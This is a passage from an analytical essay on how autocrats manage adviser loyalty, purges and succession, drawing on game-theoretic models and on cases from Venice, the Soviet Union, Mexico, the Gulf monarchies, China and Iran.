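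*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) develops the idea. In each period the ruler is either safe or vulnerable, but he doesn't know which. A cautious policy protects him in either case. A riskier policy is better for him if he is safe but brings him down if he is vulnerable. His adviser gets a signal about the danger, which is more often right if the adviser is more competent. When the signal shows danger, the adviser can warn the ruler or tell him that all is well. If he lies, the opposition rewards him if the ruler falls, but he is punished if the ruler survives.

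Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in one period out of five, and the adviser earns 10 for loyalty and loses 30 if he is caught lying. The ruler does not know what the opposition would pay the adviser. Suppose these rewards average 50, with small ones common and large ones rare (an exponential distribution). The results are then:

| How often the adviser's signal is right | Reward needed to make him lie | Chance that the ruler falls | How often the ruler pays for caution |
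|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 117 | 9% | 40% |
| 75% | 63 | 9% | 25% |
| 90% | 28 | 12% | 11% |
| 100% | 10 | 16% | 4% |

When an adviser who is right 90% of the time sees a sign of danger, he can be 69% sure the ruler is vulnerable. An adviser who is right 60% of the time can be only 27% sure, so he needs a much larger reward to risk betraying the ruler. A perfect adviser will betray the ruler for anything more than his salary. The weakest adviser in the table is more loyal, but he raises so many false alarms that the ruler takes precautions twice as often as necessary.

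A ruler who could retire comfortably may accept a slightly higher risk of losing office in exchange for better advice, but one who expects to die if ousted will choose a less able adviser.

McMahon and Slantchev's alternative, an able general with a small budget, does not solve this problem, because a small budget does not stop an adviser from lying. Appointing several advisers helps more, because they have to coordinate to betray the ruler. Egorov and Sonin find that a ruler with a council can appoint abler members than a ruler with a single adviser, although he still chooses less able ones as his stakes rise. The trade-off depends on abler subordinates being harder to trust, which need not be true of AI systems.

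Rulers can also change course when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger. Saddam Hussein had weakened Iraq's army by promoting officers for their loyalty. Once he saw that losing the war with Iran could drive him from power, he began to promote on merit and let commanders train and communicate more freely. Sudduth writes that the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988.

### How repression makes defeat more dangerous

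A ruler who kills his opponents faces fewer challengers for a while, but he also gives the next challenger a reason to kill him. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. A ruler who has executed a rival would probably do so again if he returned to power, so an opponent who defeats him has good reason to execute him.

A ruler who has executed rivals has more to lose, so he chooses less able advisers to be safer from betrayal. They give him worse advice, which makes a serious mistake more likely. His reputation is already bad, so executing the next rival does little further damage to it. Egorov and Sonin call a regime caught in this cycle a *degenerate autocracy*.

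The cycle can begin simply because people expect it. If rulers expect to be killed when they lose power, whatever they have done, they gain nothing by sparing a defeated rival. If they expect to survive, sparing rivals can be the better choice, and they can risk appointing more capable advisers. Seventeen of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once, so losing power there often did not end a career. In the model, the violent outcome is always possible, but the peaceful one is possible only under some conditions, and is more likely when executing a rival does little to reduce the threat from new challengers.

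The paper's main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin had given high government posts to seven former bodyguards, and before the invasion he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not support it. This is consistent with the theory, but it is hard to know whether more capable advisers would have changed his mind, and a list of famous disasters leaves out repressive rulers who avoided disaster.

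Galtieri's invasion of the Falklands, another of the paper's examples, fits the theory less well. The theory mainly concerns rulers whose judgement deteriorates over a long period of repression, but Galtieri had been president for less than four months and his colleagues could still remove him. The paper does cite broader research which found that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their time in office. It also discusses an apparent exception, Francisco Franco, who brought capable economic reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, nearly two decades after he took power, but only after repression had fallen sharply.

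### China's generals, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping, who ended the collective leadership of his predecessors, has removed most of China's top commanders since 2023. Early targets included the defence minister, Li Shangfu, and leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

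In January 2026 the Chinese government put the country's highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation along with Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both lost their seats on the state's military commission on 28 August. That left two of the original seven members active, one of them Xi Jinping, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

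The party expelled both generals in September. In late October it confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 senior figures, not all of them soldiers. The best overall figure for the military comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which estimated in February 2026 that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022 (Li, 2026, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*).

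These purges have been far less deadly than Stalin's, but they reach well into the elite. The party elected 205 full members of its Central Committee in 2022, and 162 attended the October 2026 meeting, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Illness or death may explain some of the absences.

The party's explanation for removing Zhang and Liu is corruption. State media said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). The charge may well be true, since generals control large budgets and many promotions. But if corruption is widespread, it does not explain why Xi removed these particular men. The Straits Times reported that the leadership also accused both of disloyalty, in *China expels two top generals from party and military,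 alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

Some observers see a struggle between factions. He Weidong and Zhang Youxia had different networks in the army, and some analysts thought in 2025 that Zhang's side was winning. Zhang's fall a few months later makes it unlikely that one faction simply won, though Xi could have used each network against the other. In Li's article, unnamed insiders describe a power struggle within the party, but outsiders cannot check the claim, and the article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party.

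Others think Xi is consolidating his power. Hürriyet Daily News, in *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026), mentions analysts who believe he is preparing to extend his rule at the party congress due in late 2027. Sudduth suggests that Xi need not have suspected Zhang of plotting. A respected general who stays in a powerful post for years can build his own following, so a ruler may remove him as a precaution.

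Xi's consolidation of power seems to best explain which officers were removed and when, though at least some of the corruption charges appear to be real. Xi had promoted many of these officers himself, and no visible resistance followed their removal. Wright (2026) notes in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* that Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, has joined the Politburo. Still, almost any dismissal can look like consolidation afterwards, and Zhang's promotion would also make sense if Xi's main aim was to fight corruption.

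The harm to the military is already apparent. Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts in August 2026, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few serving generals with combat experience, which both gained in conflicts with Vietnam. Sudduth expects that developing younger replacements will take several years.

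She argues that Xi's purge of experienced commanders makes a war less likely in the near future, because a ruler who plans to fight usually keeps such commanders. But the purge also leaves fewer people able to stop Xi if he decides to start a war, and his remaining officers have less reason to tell him that the army is not ready.

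## Succession after a ruler dies or is removed

After Stalin's purges, no colleague was able to remove him, and none had an agreed right to succeed him. Any ruler who lasts long enough must choose whether to name an heir, and the danger in either choice is called the *successor's dilemma*. If he names one, the heir would gain by getting rid of him early, and can build a following among officials who want to please the next ruler. The political scientist John Herz called this the *crown-prince problem* in 1952. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters expect a fight when he dies. They then have less reason to stay loyal as he ages, and some may try to seize power first.

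Most autocrats avoid naming an heir, according to *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022). One reason is that an heir can turn on the ruler who chose him, as happened in Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in March 2019, after 29 years, and handed the office to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. Nazarbayev kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and had Nazarbayev's ally Karim Massimov, the intelligence chief, arrested.

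Naming an heir can turn the rest of the elite against a ruler. Many observers think this happened in Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak wanted his son Gamal to succeed him. But *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, a game-theoretic study, finds that an heir can protect a ruler from other challengers, although the heir is also a danger to the ruler. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015), in *Successor's Dilemma*, conclude that rulers name successors only when they can remove them. Mao Zedong's first designated successor, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China.

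Tullock's answer was to choose a son as successor, because a son is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler has 20 years to live, and a coup against him would succeed half the time; if it failed, the plotter would be killed. A son who expects to live another 45 years would rule for 25 of them if he waited. A coup would give him 22.5 years on average (half of 45), so he waits. A brother with 25 years left would rule for only five if he waited, but for 12.5 on average if he tried a coup.

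The son's patience also depends on how sure he is of inheriting. If there were a one-in-five chance that his father would choose somebody else, waiting would be worth only 20 years and he would do better to rebel. This is an argument for *primogeniture*, the rule that the eldest son inherits, over letting the ruler choose. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, blamed "a thousand revolutions" on the Russian law that let the tsar pick any heir.

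### European monarchies from 1000 to 1800

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. They compared primogeniture with elective monarchy, in which nobles chose the king, usually from within the royal family, and with seniority, in which the ruler's next brother inherited before any of the ruler's sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

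| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

The differences in deposition risk between succession systems could arise because strong kings were better able to impose primogeniture. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their system. The risk of deposition under primogeniture was about a third of the risk under election, while under seniority it was more than twice as high. This comparison controls for lasting differences between countries, but a king might still have adopted primogeniture just as his power was growing. The study also counts a succession law only if it produced at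 least one orderly succession, so it leaves out laws that failed at the first attempt.

Elective kings had no designated heir, while kings under seniority had one who could not wait long to inherit. The figures therefore suggest that an impatient heir was more dangerous to a king than having no designated heir. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a brother who seizes the throne thereby becomes the successor.

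Monarchs with parliaments faced about half the risk of deposition in comparisons across countries, but this advantage disappeared in comparisons within the same country. A clear succession rule may have protected monarchs more reliably than a parliament did.

Primogeniture could weaken a state militarily, because it could put a child or an incompetent heir on the throne. For the first 200 to 300 years, it raised the risk that a foreign enemy would depose the monarch, and only later lowered it. But of the 19 states that used it throughout the period, ten still existed at the end and only one had been conquered. All 11 states that never used it lost their independence, nine of them to conquest. Several of those nine lay in the path of the Ottoman Empire, so they had disadvantages other than their succession laws.

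Kokkonen and Sundell studied civil wars in 28 European states over 800 years, in work quoted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020). They looked at successions that followed a monarch's natural death, because politics has little influence on when such deaths happen. These successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but less so under primogeniture. Dynasties also lasted longer under primogeniture in a sample of 27 monarchies, according to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. A dynasty's survival doesn't show that its members avoided infighting, since the same family could keep the throne after a war between two princes that killed thousands of people.

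### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

The remaining absolute monarchies show a similar pattern. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 44 monarchs in nine states who came to the throne after 1900. No monarch had been deposed in the three states with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco), but at least one had been in each of the other six. The sample is only nine states, so other differences between them could easily explain the result.

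Dictators who are not monarchs also sometimes pass power to their sons. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, tested Tullock's argument on 258 such rulers since the Second World War. Where a ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from the party. Where no party had chosen a ruler before, the elite tended to accept his son. An untalented son may suit them because they all know who he is and can agree on him without a fight. The Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti kept power this way.

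A formal succession rule can serve the same purpose as having a son as heir. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. Under such rules, some ambitious officials stand to gain more by waiting their turn than by plotting, which makes it harder for plotters to recruit enough people. But as with legislatures, a ruler may be more willing to accept such a rule if he already feels safe.

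A party can also replace its leader before he becomes too strong, as Egorov and Sonin show by extending the elimination model. Suppose three factions have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the faction that holds the leadership gains 1 each year. If the strongest faction leads, the group remains stable as that faction's power rises to 6 and then 7. At 8 it could expel the other two, so they vote to replace the leader while it is at 7. Egorov and Sonin cite Mexico's former ruling party, which changed presidents regularly for decades, as a successful example. The method works only if the weaker factions can see how strong the leader is becoming, which Stalin's colleagues failed to do.

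### Whether to kill a defeated rival

When no rule settles the succession, the winner of the fight must choose whether to execute or spare the loser. Egorov and Sonin model this choice as the *killing game*. In a simple version, chance decides who wins. If the winner spares the loser, the loser challenges him again the next year. If the winner executes him, he gets a year without a challenger before a new one appears.

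Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, a year in power is worth 1, and everyone values each year in power at 90% of the year before. If winners spare losers who have never killed anyone, two rivals can take turns in power for as long as they live, and a winner who spares his rival can expect a total of 5.5. A winner who kills his rival can expect only 3.2, because he gains one safe year but will die the first time he loses. If winners kill every loser, sparing a rival is worth 2.4 and killing him is still worth 3.2.

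Either pattern can therefore last in this example. But if everyone valued next year's income at less than about 73% of this year's, the winner would kill his rival even when others were prepared to spare losers.

A ruler who takes over after a natural death is less likely to kill rivals than one who has just defeated a ruler who did so. Some losers could save themselves by promising never to compete again, but a prince cannot credibly give up a claim he holds by birth. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect deposed rulers to face execution more often in dynastic monarchies than in military dictatorships. Primogeniture may make depositions less common but more likely to end in death.

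### The Soviet succession, 1953 to 1957

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, the men who took over had good reason to expect that whoever lost a power struggle would be killed. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government, and Lavrentiy Beria took charge of a ministry that combined the ordinary and secret police. Nikita Khrushchev soon became the leading figure in the party's secretariat, after Malenkov gave up his place there.

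Beria moved quickly to undo some of Stalin's policies. Before the end of March, he had proposed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. He also controlled the police and their files, and his colleagues feared that he would use them. Khrushchev sounded out the others separately and won over Malenkov, who had been Beria's closest ally. On 26 June they denounced Beria at a meeting of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. The police answered to Beria, so the plotters had a group of army officers, including Marshal Zhukov, arrest him. A secret court convicted him that December, and a general shot him the same day.

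Malenkov lost his post as head of the government in February 1955 but kept his seat on the Presidium. In June 1957 he joined Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and others in trying to remove Khrushchev as party leader. Seven of the Presidium's 11 full members backed the attempt. Khrushchev refused to go, insisting that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. Zhukov provided military aircraft to bring the committee's members to Moscow. Many of them owed their careers to Khrushchev, and the committee backed him and expelled his leading opponents.

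Khrushchev spared the lives of the rivals who tried to remove him in June 1957. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich to manage a potash works in the Urals. Four months later he dismissed Zhukov, whose help had been crucial in defeating them and in arresting Beria in 1953. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension.

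This fits the killing game only loosely. Khrushchev had helped to kill Beria, so a strict rule of executing killers would have required his execution in 1964. But in the model, winners can overlook a few killings and execute only rivals who have ordered more, and something like this may have happened here. The leaders had also lived through Stalin's terror and wanted to prevent its return.

The Soviet Communist Party kept power throughout the struggle to succeed Stalin. Myron Rush, an American specialist on Soviet politics, wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that dictatorships cycle through stable rule, a succession crisis, and then either a resolution or the end of the system. The Soviet fight stayed inside institutions that both sides wanted to preserve. Khrushchev's opponents accepted the Central Committee's decision in 1957 instead of calling for popular support or trying to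 split the army.

### Deaths in office

The Soviet regime's survival was typical. In *When Dictators Die*, a 2016 article, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined 79 autocrats who had died in office of natural causes since 1946 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. When leaders left in other ways, including coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, the regime was intact a year later in only 43% of cases.

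President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after about 25 years in power. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, instead. Researchers who use the case as an example called the transition "remarkably unremarkable" in an account of their work published by Good Authority.

When a ruler dies naturally, the generals and ministers keep their posts and share an interest in protecting them. If the ruler was ill for several months first, the elite may also have had time to agree on a successor. A coup, by contrast, requires someone to organise a force, and afterwards the winner has followers to reward and the losers have reason to resist.

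But the comparison overstates how safe a regime is after its ruler dies, because rulers who die in office tend to have been secure already. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz show this in their later study of 181 leaders in power between 1992 and 2019, which excludes monarchies. Among those who ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% fell to coups. A regime might be in much more danger if a weak ruler died in his second year.

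The high survival rate is still a serious problem for the claim that small ruling groups cannot outlast their leaders. It also seems to conflict with the civil wars that followed monarchs' deaths in Europe. One explanation may be that modern states' permanent armies and bureaucracies make it harder for a disappointed heir to raise troops. Another is that a regime can survive a civil war over the succession, as royal families often did.

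### Iran in 2026

Iran's recent succession was a harder test than one after a natural death. On 28 February 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was 86 and had not publicly named a successor. The strike also killed much of the senior leadership, according to Vatanka's *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic republic* (2026). PBS noted that President Ebrahim Raisi, whom many had expected to compete for the post, had died in a helicopter crash in 2024.

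The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, took about a week to appoint Khamenei's son Mojtaba. It was the first time since the 1979 revolution that the office had passed from father to son. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported signs of a rift among officials before the announcement. According to Republic World's *Iran's Assembly of Experts Selects Mojtaba Khamenei*, the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, reportedly put pressure on the clerics. Mojtaba had never held government office, so his appointment fits Tullock's idea that an elite may settle on a son to avoid a fight.

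Iran's new supreme leader has not appeared in public since he was injured in the strike. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he neither attended the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July nor sent a written message. That month, ynet's *Conservatives vs. conservatives* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that rival factions and Guard generals were fighting over the regime's future, with one camp wanting a deal with the United States and the other opposing concessions.

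By December, Mojtaba Khamenei was consolidating power, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026). In August he had put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. The regime has survived for nine months since an enemy killed its leader, despite open quarrels. The conflict with the United States may have helped by making a split more dangerous for everyone in the elite, so the rivalry could get worse once the conflict ends.

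### Whether longer lives would solve the problem

A regime can survive its ruler's death and still change a great deal. Stalin's successors ended mass terror, and Mao's opened China's economy to private business and foreign trade. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that succession has been the main source of ideological change in totalitarian states. If he is right, greatly extending rulers' lives would remove one of the main ways such states become less harsh.

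*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists human immortality among the developments that together might fix the world's values in place. It also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. The figure is low because most dictators lose power long before they would die of old age.

Roughly one dictator in six since 1946 has died in office of natural causes. If ending ageing helped only these rulers, an average gain of four years across all dictators would mean an average of about 24 more years for each of them. A 4% risk of removal each year would produce about that gain. At that rate, about one in eight of these rulers would last another 50 years and one in 60 another century. Ending ageing alone would therefore make some long reigns much longer but very few of them permanent.

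This assumes that the risk of removal would stay the same, which is doubtful. A ruler who does not age has less need of an heir, and his supporters need not worry that illness will soon end their income. Both could lower the risk, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a leader's fatal illness can raise the risk of a coup. But Tullock's patient son would have a stronger reason to attempt a coup himself. In the earlier example, he would rule for 25 years if he let his father die naturally. If his father never aged, he could expect to inherit only after an accident or somebody else's coup.

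## Oligarchies and collective leaderships that lasted

Between 1268 and 1797 the nobles of Venice elected 75 heads of state, called doges, who held office for life and had no designated heir. This combination was dangerous for Europe's elective kings, about half of whom lost their thrones to domestic opponents, but Venice's nobles maintained it for five centuries. Marino Falier, the only doge of that period who plotted to overthrow the rest of the nobility, was beheaded in 1355 after less than a year in office.

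### Venice, 1297 to 1797

Venice's early doges had been closer to kings. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) traces the family ties of every doge from 810 and finds that most who ruled before 1032 came from three dynasties. Merchants who had grown rich on trade with Constantinople then stopped doges from appointing their successors. In 1172, after a mob killed a doge whose naval expedition had failed, the leading merchants created an elected parliament, the Great Council. Within about 20 years, a doge could do almost nothing without the approval of a small council that answered to the Great Council.

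Seats on Venice's Great Council changed hands often. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families had come in. Some of the oldest families were losing ground, and in February 1297 they won a vote that made it easy for recent members to keep their seats and hard for anyone else to get one. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat on the council could join it. Historians call these restrictions the *Serrata*, or closure.

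The Serrata, or closure, of Venice's council enlarged the ruling group from about 415 members to about 950, because its leaders admitted families who might have led a revolt if they had been shut out. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. Venice's leaders made themselves safer by sharing the spoils with more people, whereas Tullock expected a ruling coalition to shrink so that fewer people would share them.

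Membership also became much more secure. Before the closure, 1.2% of families dropped out of the council each year, compared with 0.14% afterwards. At those rates, a family's chance of losing its place within 50 years fell from about 45% to 7%. A noble who lost a political fight could therefore still expect his sons to sit on the council.

Commoners lost out under this arrangement. The nobles kept the most profitable trade, carried in state-owned galleys, for themselves. Among the surviving contracts of one common type for financing voyages, commoners took part in 51% of those from 1241 to 1261 but only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

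The first decades after the Serrata were violent. Armed men tried to force their way back into politics in 1300, and nobles led a larger revolt in 1310. Historians disagree about whether the rebels of 1310 opposed the Serrata or were pursuing personal and family quarrels. Within a month of the revolt, the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels. The Ten became a permanent security service and later tried Falier.

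The head of a secret police force can use it to seize power, as Beria's colleagues feared he would in 1953. Venice's nobles guarded against this by limiting how long anyone could serve on the Council of Ten, which ran their secret police. According to History Walks Venice's *Consiglio dei Dieci*, members served for one year and could not serve again for another year, and no two could come from the same family. The doge and his six councillors sat with them, bringing the total to 17. A state lawyer also had to attend, and according to a University of Padua lecture, he could suspend a decision until the members had debated it again.

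These limits did not stop a few families from dominating the Ten. Puga and Trefler cite an estimate that as few as 20 families controlled it in the fourteenth century. The Ten later took over much of Venice's foreign policy and finance. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect the extra members who had been sitting with the Ten, and the Ten then had to return many of its powers to the Senate. The larger body could therefore still discipline the smaller one nearly three centuries after the closure.

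### How Venice chose a doge

The election of a doge took ten rounds. Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then drew nine of those 30. The nine elected a committee of 40, which a draw cut to 12. The 12 elected 25, a draw cut the 25 to nine, and the nine elected 45. A last draw left 11, who elected the 41 men who chose the doge. He needed at least 25 of their votes. No committee could contain two members of the same family.

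Molinari (2020, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*) thinks the nobles designed the procedure for electing the doge to keep any one family from installing its candidate and gaining permanent control. Nobody could know in advance which 41 men to bribe. The large majorities required also protected minorities. In the third round, for example, each name needed the approval of seven of the nine electors, so any three could block it.

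Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how much the election procedure helped a minority when 480 voters were split into two factions. A faction of 138, or 29% of the voters, had a better than even chance of forcing the majority to negotiate with it. A minority could also win the office, though its chance was always smaller than its share of the voters. A faction could therefore tolerate losing one election, since the next might go differently.

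The nobles also made the office of doge less worth fighting over. Each new doge swore an oath that listed what he could not do. The oath grew from about a dozen pages in the earliest surviving versions to more than 300 for the last doge, according to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*. Doges also had to pay some state expenses themselves.

Venice's system protected its established families well. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges came from families that had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. The republic ended only in May 1797, when Napoleon's army threatened the city and the council voted to dissolve itself.

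### Greek oligarchies

Many Greek cities in the fifth and fourth centuries BC reserved public office for men with enough property, perhaps the richest 10 to 15% of male citizens according to ELISME's *The ancient origins of oligarchy*. Simonton's *Classical Greek Oligarchy* (2017) treats these governments as authoritarian regimes that the rich built to prevent democracy. He argues that they survived as long as their members stayed united and ordinary citizens could not organise.

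Rhodes (2017), in *Matthew Simonton*, a book review, describes how oligarchs kept one another equal. They voted in secret, which made it harder for a powerful man to punish those who opposed him. Laws against luxury limited how far anyone could outshine his colleagues. Officials settled quarrels before they grew dangerous, and if a member still seemed a threat, the others united to exile him. Acting together eased the free-riding problem, since no single member had to take the risk of confronting him. Oligarchs who let ordinary citizens vote in an assembly often made them vote in public, where they could be intimidated.

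Members of the Thirty, who ruled Athens with Spartan backing in 404 and 403 BC, ignored such rules. They executed more than 1,500 people and soon disagreed about how far to go. One member, Theramenes, wanted to share power more widely. When he defended himself before the council and seemed to be winning, his rival Critias brought in young men with daggers, struck him off the list of citizens entitled to a trial, and had him executed. Democratic rebels killed Critias in battle a few months later, and the regime fell in 403.

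Anderson (2018) points out in *Matthew Simonton. Classical Greek Oligarchy* that other oligarchies, including those in Corinth and Thebes, lasted much longer. Simonton finds that when they fell, it was often because a member turned against the group. An outside shock might tempt one oligarch to make himself tyrant before a colleague could, or a man who had lost out might lead the common people against the rest.

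The evidence is thin, and Rhodes thinks Simonton sometimes draws stronger conclusions than it supports. Some of his examples come from tyrannies, and some of the practices he describes may have existed only in the writings of theorists and hostile democrats. In his book, Simonton assumed that oligarchs offered their subjects almost nothing, but he later argued in *Sōphrōn Eunomia* that they tried to justify their rule by promising consistent enforcement of the law and better military discipline. He still thinks they never persuaded most people.

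### Mexico's ruling party, 1929 to 2000

In its first four decades of independence, Mexico changed presidents about every nine months. Its leaders were still killing one another in the 1920s. Álvaro Obregón, a general and former president, had the constitution changed so that he could return to office, won the 1928 election and was murdered before taking office. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, then persuaded the country's factions to join a single party, which eventually became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). Boix and Svolik report that about a quarter of the army rebelled against the new party in 1929, and that this was the last such revolt.

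Calles controlled the presidents who followed him until one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, replaced Calles's supporters in the government and the army and had him flown out of the country in 1936. From then on, a Mexican president had enormous power for six years, chose the party's next candidate, and left office for good.

The new president had the strongest reason to enforce this rule, because he had the most to lose if his predecessor stayed in charge. He also had the means, since he now controlled the army and appointments. An ambitious minister whom he passed over could hope for a good post under the next president, and knew exactly when that president would take office. In 1933 Mexico also barred members of Congress from serving consecutive terms. In Magaloni's account, the party keeps its members loyal by promising them future jobs, and under Mexico's rules such jobs regularly became vacant.

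According to Boix and Svolik, a president's chosen successor had to be acceptable to the party's officials, the labour unions and the state governments. Around 1950, supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested that he might stay in office, but the idea failed after other senior figures, including Cárdenas, opposed it.

The arrangement weakened when losing candidates could leave the PRI and run against it. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former president's son, left in 1987 after failing to open up the selection of the party's presidential candidate. He ran against the party the next year and lost an election that many Mexicans believe the government rigged. Magaloni finds that ruling parties that allow rivals to compete do not last as long as those that ban them. In 1994 a gunman killed the PRI's presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio. President Ernesto Zedillo later gave up the right to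 name his successor, and the party lost the presidency in 2000 after holding it for 71 years.

### Ruling families in the Gulf

Some Middle Eastern monarchies survived the twentieth century, while those of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran fell. The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *All in the Family* (1999) that the monarchies of Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates survived because the ruling family as a whole had taken over the state. Its members ran the most important ministries, including those that controlled the military and police. In the monarchies that fell, the king had largely kept his relatives out of such posts, so few princes were in place to stop officers who turned on him.

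In Herb's account, the princes in these families bargain over a succession, and once it is clear who will win, the rest hurry to join him, much as Tullock's plotters do. But the winner usually gives the losers ministries or money instead of expelling them. A loser has good reason to accept, because appealing to the army or the public could bring down the family he lives off.

The family can also remove a bad ruler. Senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964, with the approval of the country's leading clerics, and put his brother Faisal on the throne. For decades afterwards, three other brothers, Sultan, Nayef and Abdullah, ran the army, the police and the National Guard respectively, so none of them could easily have seized power from the others.

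King Salman and his son Mohammed ended this balance. Mohammed bin Salman became defence minister in 2015 and crown prince in June 2017, replacing his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, who also lost the interior ministry. That November the government detained dozens of princes and businessmen, and Abdullah's son Mutaib lost the National Guard. By then the three brothers who had built up these separate forces were dead. Salman had taken over Sultan's defence ministry in 2011, before he became king. Nayef's and Abdullah's sons had run their fathers' forces for less than a decade, which probably made them easier to remove. A family council that Abdullah had created to oversee the succession reportedly approved the new crown prince by 31 votes out of 34.

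Saudi Arabia's ruling group became smaller but did not collapse. The other ruling families have continued to share power, though not always peacefully. Qatar's emir, for example, was abroad in 1995 when his son overthrew him.

### The Soviet Union after 1964 and China after Mao

The Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964 agreed that one man should no longer lead both the party and the government, as Khrushchev had. Leonid Brezhnev became head of the party and Alexei Kosygin head of the government. In 1966 they dropped Khrushchev's rule that a fixed share of each party committee's members had to be replaced at each election. Officials could now expect to keep their jobs for life, so they had little reason to plot.

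Brezhnev gradually became much stronger than his colleagues. He pushed several of them out of the Politburo and in 1977 took the post of head of state from Nikolai Podgorny. But the losers retired or took lesser jobs instead of being shot.

Job security limited infighting among Soviet leaders, but it also left the country with an ageing leadership. By the early 1980s the average member of the Politburo was about 70, and three party leaders died in office in 28 months. In 1985 the surviving members chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who at 54 was the youngest of them. He retired many of the old guard and allowed contested elections. In August 1991, several of his own senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power. The attempt failed within three days and destroyed what remained of the party's authority. The Soviet Union was dissolved by the end of the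 year.

China's leaders tried harder to make officials leave office. Deng Xiaoping, who became the country's most powerful figure after Mao's death, argued in 1980 against both concentrating power in one person and letting officials serve for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. From the late 1990s the party's top leaders also followed an informal retirement age, which settled at 68. The Politburo Standing Committee made the decisions, and each of its five to nine members was responsible for part of the government.

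The arrangement produced two orderly changes of leader, from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao in 2002 and from Hu to Xi Jinping in 2012. But its rules depended on a few old men with great prestige. In the 1980s Deng and other elderly veterans, some of whom held no senior office, forced out two party leaders, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Deng also picked Hu Jintao as a future leader a decade before he took over. By 2012 nearly all of these veterans had died.

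Xi used an anti-corruption campaign to imprison potential rivals, including Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee, whose rank would once have protected him. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two. The most powerful post, general secretary of the party, had never had a formal term limit. Xi took a third term as general secretary in 2022 and filled the Standing Committee with his allies.

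### The cases compared

| Case | Size of group | Main device | Who enforced it | Duration | How it ended |
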